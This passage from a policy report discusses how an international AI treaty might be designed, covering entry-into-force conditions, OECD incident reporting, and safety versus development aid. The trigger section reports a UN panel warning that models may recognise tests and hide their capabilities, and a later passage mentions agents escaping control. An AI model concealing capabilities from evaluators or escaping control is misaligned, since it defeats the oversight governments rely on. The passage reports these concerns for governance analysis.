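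Another kind of condition addresses the fear of acting alone by letting a treaty take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the harmful chemicals. Early signatories therefore did not have to cut back while most of the industry continued elsewhere. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it.

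But such a condition gives holdouts a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China.

The trigger may be the hardest part to get right. The UN panel warns that models may recognise a test and hide what they can do, so the trigger might never operate. A government whose companies are ahead would also have an incentive to dispute bad results or delay the tests. And by the time a test shows that a model is too dangerous, the model already exists and someone could steal it. The trigger would have to operate well before that point, so governments would again have to agree on how much caution is enough. They failed to do so in Paris, even without a treaty at stake.

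No government is known to have formally proposed a treaty of this kind. The designs may still be useful if a serious incident makes governments willing to negotiate one, because negotiators would have a text to start from.

### What G7 and OECD reporting achieves

Voluntary reporting requires much less than a treaty. In 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire that companies can use to report how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers.

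The questionnaire covers how companies identify risks, test models and protect them from theft. Researchers can compare the answers, and a company may be embarrassed to abandon a procedure it has described in public. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and companies face no penalty for not taking part. Political support also looks weak. The framework was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they issued at their June summit, according to Brookings.

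The OECD has had more influence on legal definitions. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same definition of an AI system that OECD countries agreed on in November 2023, a month before negotiators settled the Act's main points. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and the EU had good reason to copy a definition its trading partners already accepted.

The OECD could do the same for AI incidents. If California counted every escape of an agent and the EU counted only those that caused damage, nobody could combine the totals or tell whether escapes were becoming more common. Participants in the Brookings meeting discussed efforts to get more governments to adopt the OECD's incident classification, and reported that New York and California had already coordinated their definitions. A shared definition would make legally required reports much more useful, though it would not itself require any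 company to report.

### Does adding development widen support?

Many governments care more about gaining access to AI than about controlling systems that do not exist yet. In the written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire. A country with almost no advanced computing power could reasonably suspect that limits on computing are a way for leading countries to stay ahead.

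Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that unequal development leaves Global South countries unable to evaluate models, audit their safety or help write standards. He recommended open-source AI, which countries can adapt to local needs (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). China stands to benefit from this recommendation because its companies release many open-source models, but the lack of expertise he described is real.

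Safety and development overlap most in testing. The UN panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A government that learned to test models in its own languages could protect its citizens now, and its experts could help judge more dangerous models later.

The two aims conflict over distributing the most capable models. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. A treaty that capped computing power would also restrict countries that hope to catch up, unless it gave them something in return.

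The summits suggest that simply putting both aims in the same declaration weakens the focus on safety, although the change of government in Washington makes it hard to be sure. The UN panel's report covers both aims without weakening that focus, but the panel did not have to negotiate the text with governments.

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent. At a 1990 meeting, governments agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals faster and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined the next year and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them another reason to join. Still, support grew while the rules became stricter, because the countries that received help also had to cut back.

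An AI agreement could similarly offer computing time or testing equipment to countries that report serious incidents and allow inspections of large data centres. A proposed UN AI fund could pay for this, but Baerbock said in July that it was too early to discuss figures and that the fund's priority was narrowing the digital divide. It is unconfirmed whether the General Assembly has since set up the fund. The proposal has no known safety obligations, so the fund might win many governments' support without making them more willing to limit dangerous AI.
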